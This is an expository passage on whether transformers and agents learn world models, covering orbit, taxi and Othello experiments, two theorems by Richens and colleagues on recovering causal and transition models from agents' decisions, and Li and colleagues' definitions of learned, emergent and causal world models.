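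Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But the samples were random selections from one set of predictions, so the varying formulas may only mean that no short formula fitted those predictions well. The comparison also favors the simple predictor, which received the planet's mass directly. The network could hardly infer that mass from positions, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. To compensate, the researchers gave the network two known forces from each test orbit. In another version, the two bodies had comparable masses, which can be inferred from their orbits, and the formula was still wrong.

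In a smaller test, three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received ten force values from each of five solar systems and predicted the other 440. Most of their predictions were poor. The models were not told that the values were forces, and all three are now well behind the best models.

The results for Othello suggest that a network may learn which moves are legal instead of the full state of the board. When researchers trained a network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced still allowed exactly the right moves. Its original task had required only the legal moves, so it could do well without distinguishing boards that allow the same ones.

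A model's original training can be useful even when the model scores poorly on this kind of test. A transformer trained on Othello games learned to tell which color had more tiles with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that training. Yet the untrained transformer had scored slightly better at treating identical boards alike and much better at telling different boards apart.

### A reply about the orbits

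Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the design of the network. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial code, so the network started training with no information that neighboring bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of the published network's codes explained only 86% of the variation in true position. Without accurate positions, a network cannot calculate accurate distances or forces.

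They instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training records so that small errors would not build up. What the network learned depended on how much of the past it could use. With a long record, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. When it could use only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of gravitational force.

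Both models predict undisturbed orbits well, but their predictions would differ if a collision knocked the planet onto a new orbit halfway through the record. A network that fits one ellipse to all the positions would predict the new orbit wrongly, because the earlier positions belong to a different ellipse. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions would follow the new orbit almost at once. The collision is a better test of whether a network has learned Newton's mechanics than any number of undisturbed orbits.

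The reply shows that the 2025 result is not a general limit on transformers. It does not undermine the original point about evidence, since the first network predicted orbits almost perfectly despite representing space poorly.

### What an agent must know to handle changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. Their proof shows how an outsider could reconstruct that model from the agent's decisions alone.

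The method works on the earlier example, in which A and B agree 90% of the time. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing B correctly without seeing either variable. It knows that the intervention will be do(A = 1) with probability q and do(B = 0) otherwise. If the true graph is A→B, then B = 1 has probability 0.9q. The best guess is 0 while q is small and changes to 1 when q passes 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the true graph is B→A, setting A has no effect on B, so B = 1 has probability 0.5q. The best guess is 0 for every q below 1.

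An outsider can vary q and record where the agent's guess changes. A change at 0.56 implies that B = 1 has probability 0.5/0.56, or about 0.9, under do(A = 1). The full proof recovers both the arrows and the probabilities by repeating this for each variable while holding the others fixed. It starts with the variables that directly affect the agent's reward and works back through their causes.

Observational data cannot distinguish the two graphs, so an agent needs interventions in its training data, or correct assumptions from elsewhere, to make these guesses reliably. The theorem proves that an agent that succeeds must know which graph is correct, but it does not provide that knowledge.

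The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent does well under every intervention that fixes or transforms a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of these. This includes interventions on variables that the agent cannot observe.
- Its decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its reward.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
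- The outsider knows how the reward depends on the decision and the environment.

There are also rare exceptions in which a variable's effect never changes the average reward. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the outsider recovers an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak arrows may be missing.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To assess their risks well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. But few real agents, human or artificial, do well under every possible change to every relevant variable. The second assumption also excludes most agents that act on their surroundings, such as one that sets prices in a coffee shop, although Richens and Everitt expect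 that the proof can be extended to such agents.

### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment's rules stay the same and the goals vary. The theorem covers goals of up to n steps, which can include a choice between alternative sequences of steps. It assumes the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

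The proof again looks for the point at which a decision changes. Suppose a robot has to try a sticky door 100 times, and the door opens 70% of the time. The robot can choose between two goals: that the door opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. A capable robot will choose the second goal if r is 60 and the first if r is 80. It will change its choice near r = 70, which reveals the door's probability of opening. Repeating this for every state and action gives a model that predicts what each action does. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error is at most

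√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.9 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 when n is 11, 0.045 when n is 101, and 0.014 when n is 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the standard for long enough goals.

The guarantee does not hold for single-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state can make perfect choices from which we can't infer a limit on any individual probability. Their definition also counts reaching one destination as a single step, however long the journey. The taxi networks had learned only to reach destinations, so their poor maps do not contradict the theorem.

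The two theorems cover different abilities:

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The environment | The goal |
| What an outsider can recover | Causal graph and its probabilities | Probability of each next state after each action |
| Do the agent's actions affect the environment? | No | Yes |
| Must the agent observe everything relevant? | No | Yes |

The second theorem also assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can reach any state from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents in partly observed and stochastic settings.

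Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but a real city or business has far more states, and nobody could ask an agent to choose between goals for every transition.

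A predictive model of this kind may not show which of two variables affects the other within the same step, as with satisfaction and customers in the coffee shop. An agent needs to know this only if something intervenes directly on one of them, the kind of change the 2024 theorem covers.

### A model inside the network

Both theorems show that the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses a model to make them. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the conditions of the second theorem, although it would be no more a model than the lookup table for tic-tac-toe. Filling in the table would still require information about the domain, so the theorem does limit what an agent without that information can achieve.

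Zhu (2026) still calls the concept of a world model "loosely defined" in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Li and colleagues' definition is useful here because it separates several conditions that an experiment can check.

In their basic definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can recover some aspect of the world from its internal state. Without further conditions, many uninteresting cases would qualify. They add three:

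- The model is learned if no equally simple function could recover the same thing directly from the input.
- It is emergent if no simple function could recover it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as happy or angry will naturally represent that distinction.
- It is causal if changing the representation changes some aspect of the output in the corresponding way.

Li and colleagues' main example is a network from 2017 that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its designers found that a single neuron indicated whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the best methods of the time. To test whether this information affected the output, they fixed the neuron's value while the network was writing. The network wrote negative reviews when the value was 0 and positive ones when it was 1. Li and colleagues call this a causal world model, but not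 a complete one, because the neuron alone does not determine the next character.

The taxi networks meet the basic definition, since a weighted sum of their internal values usually gave the current intersection. This worked only 10% of the time for an untrained network, so training had added most of this information. But a network can represent its location accurately and still have an incoherent map of where the streets lead. Such a map is a model of what actions do, which Li and colleagues leave outside their definition, rather than a model of the current state. To test whether a network uses its internal location, one could replace that location with another intersection, as in an interchange intervention, and check whether the next moves suit the new position.

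### Choosing what to change

Researchers can test a system's behaviour without a readable graph inside it, but they need to know a good deal about the domain. Vafa and colleagues needed the real street map to find routes that ended at the same corner, and Newton's law to judge the predicted forces. They list this as a limitation, since someone studying an unfamiliar domain would have no such reference.

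A readable graph can help a tester decide what to test. Manhattan's map has 9,846 streets, so there are about 48 million ways to close two at once, and random closures would mostly affect streets that a given trip never uses. If a system displayed its own map, a tester could find a bridge that every displayed route to some district crosses, close it, and ask for directions. If the real city has another way in, the trip would also test whether the system can use a street that its displayed map omits.

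How a system routes drivers after a bridge closes can differ from what its displayed map implies. If it finds the other way in, it uses information the map leaves out. A system that keeps sending drivers over the closed bridge may still have a perfect map but not use it.
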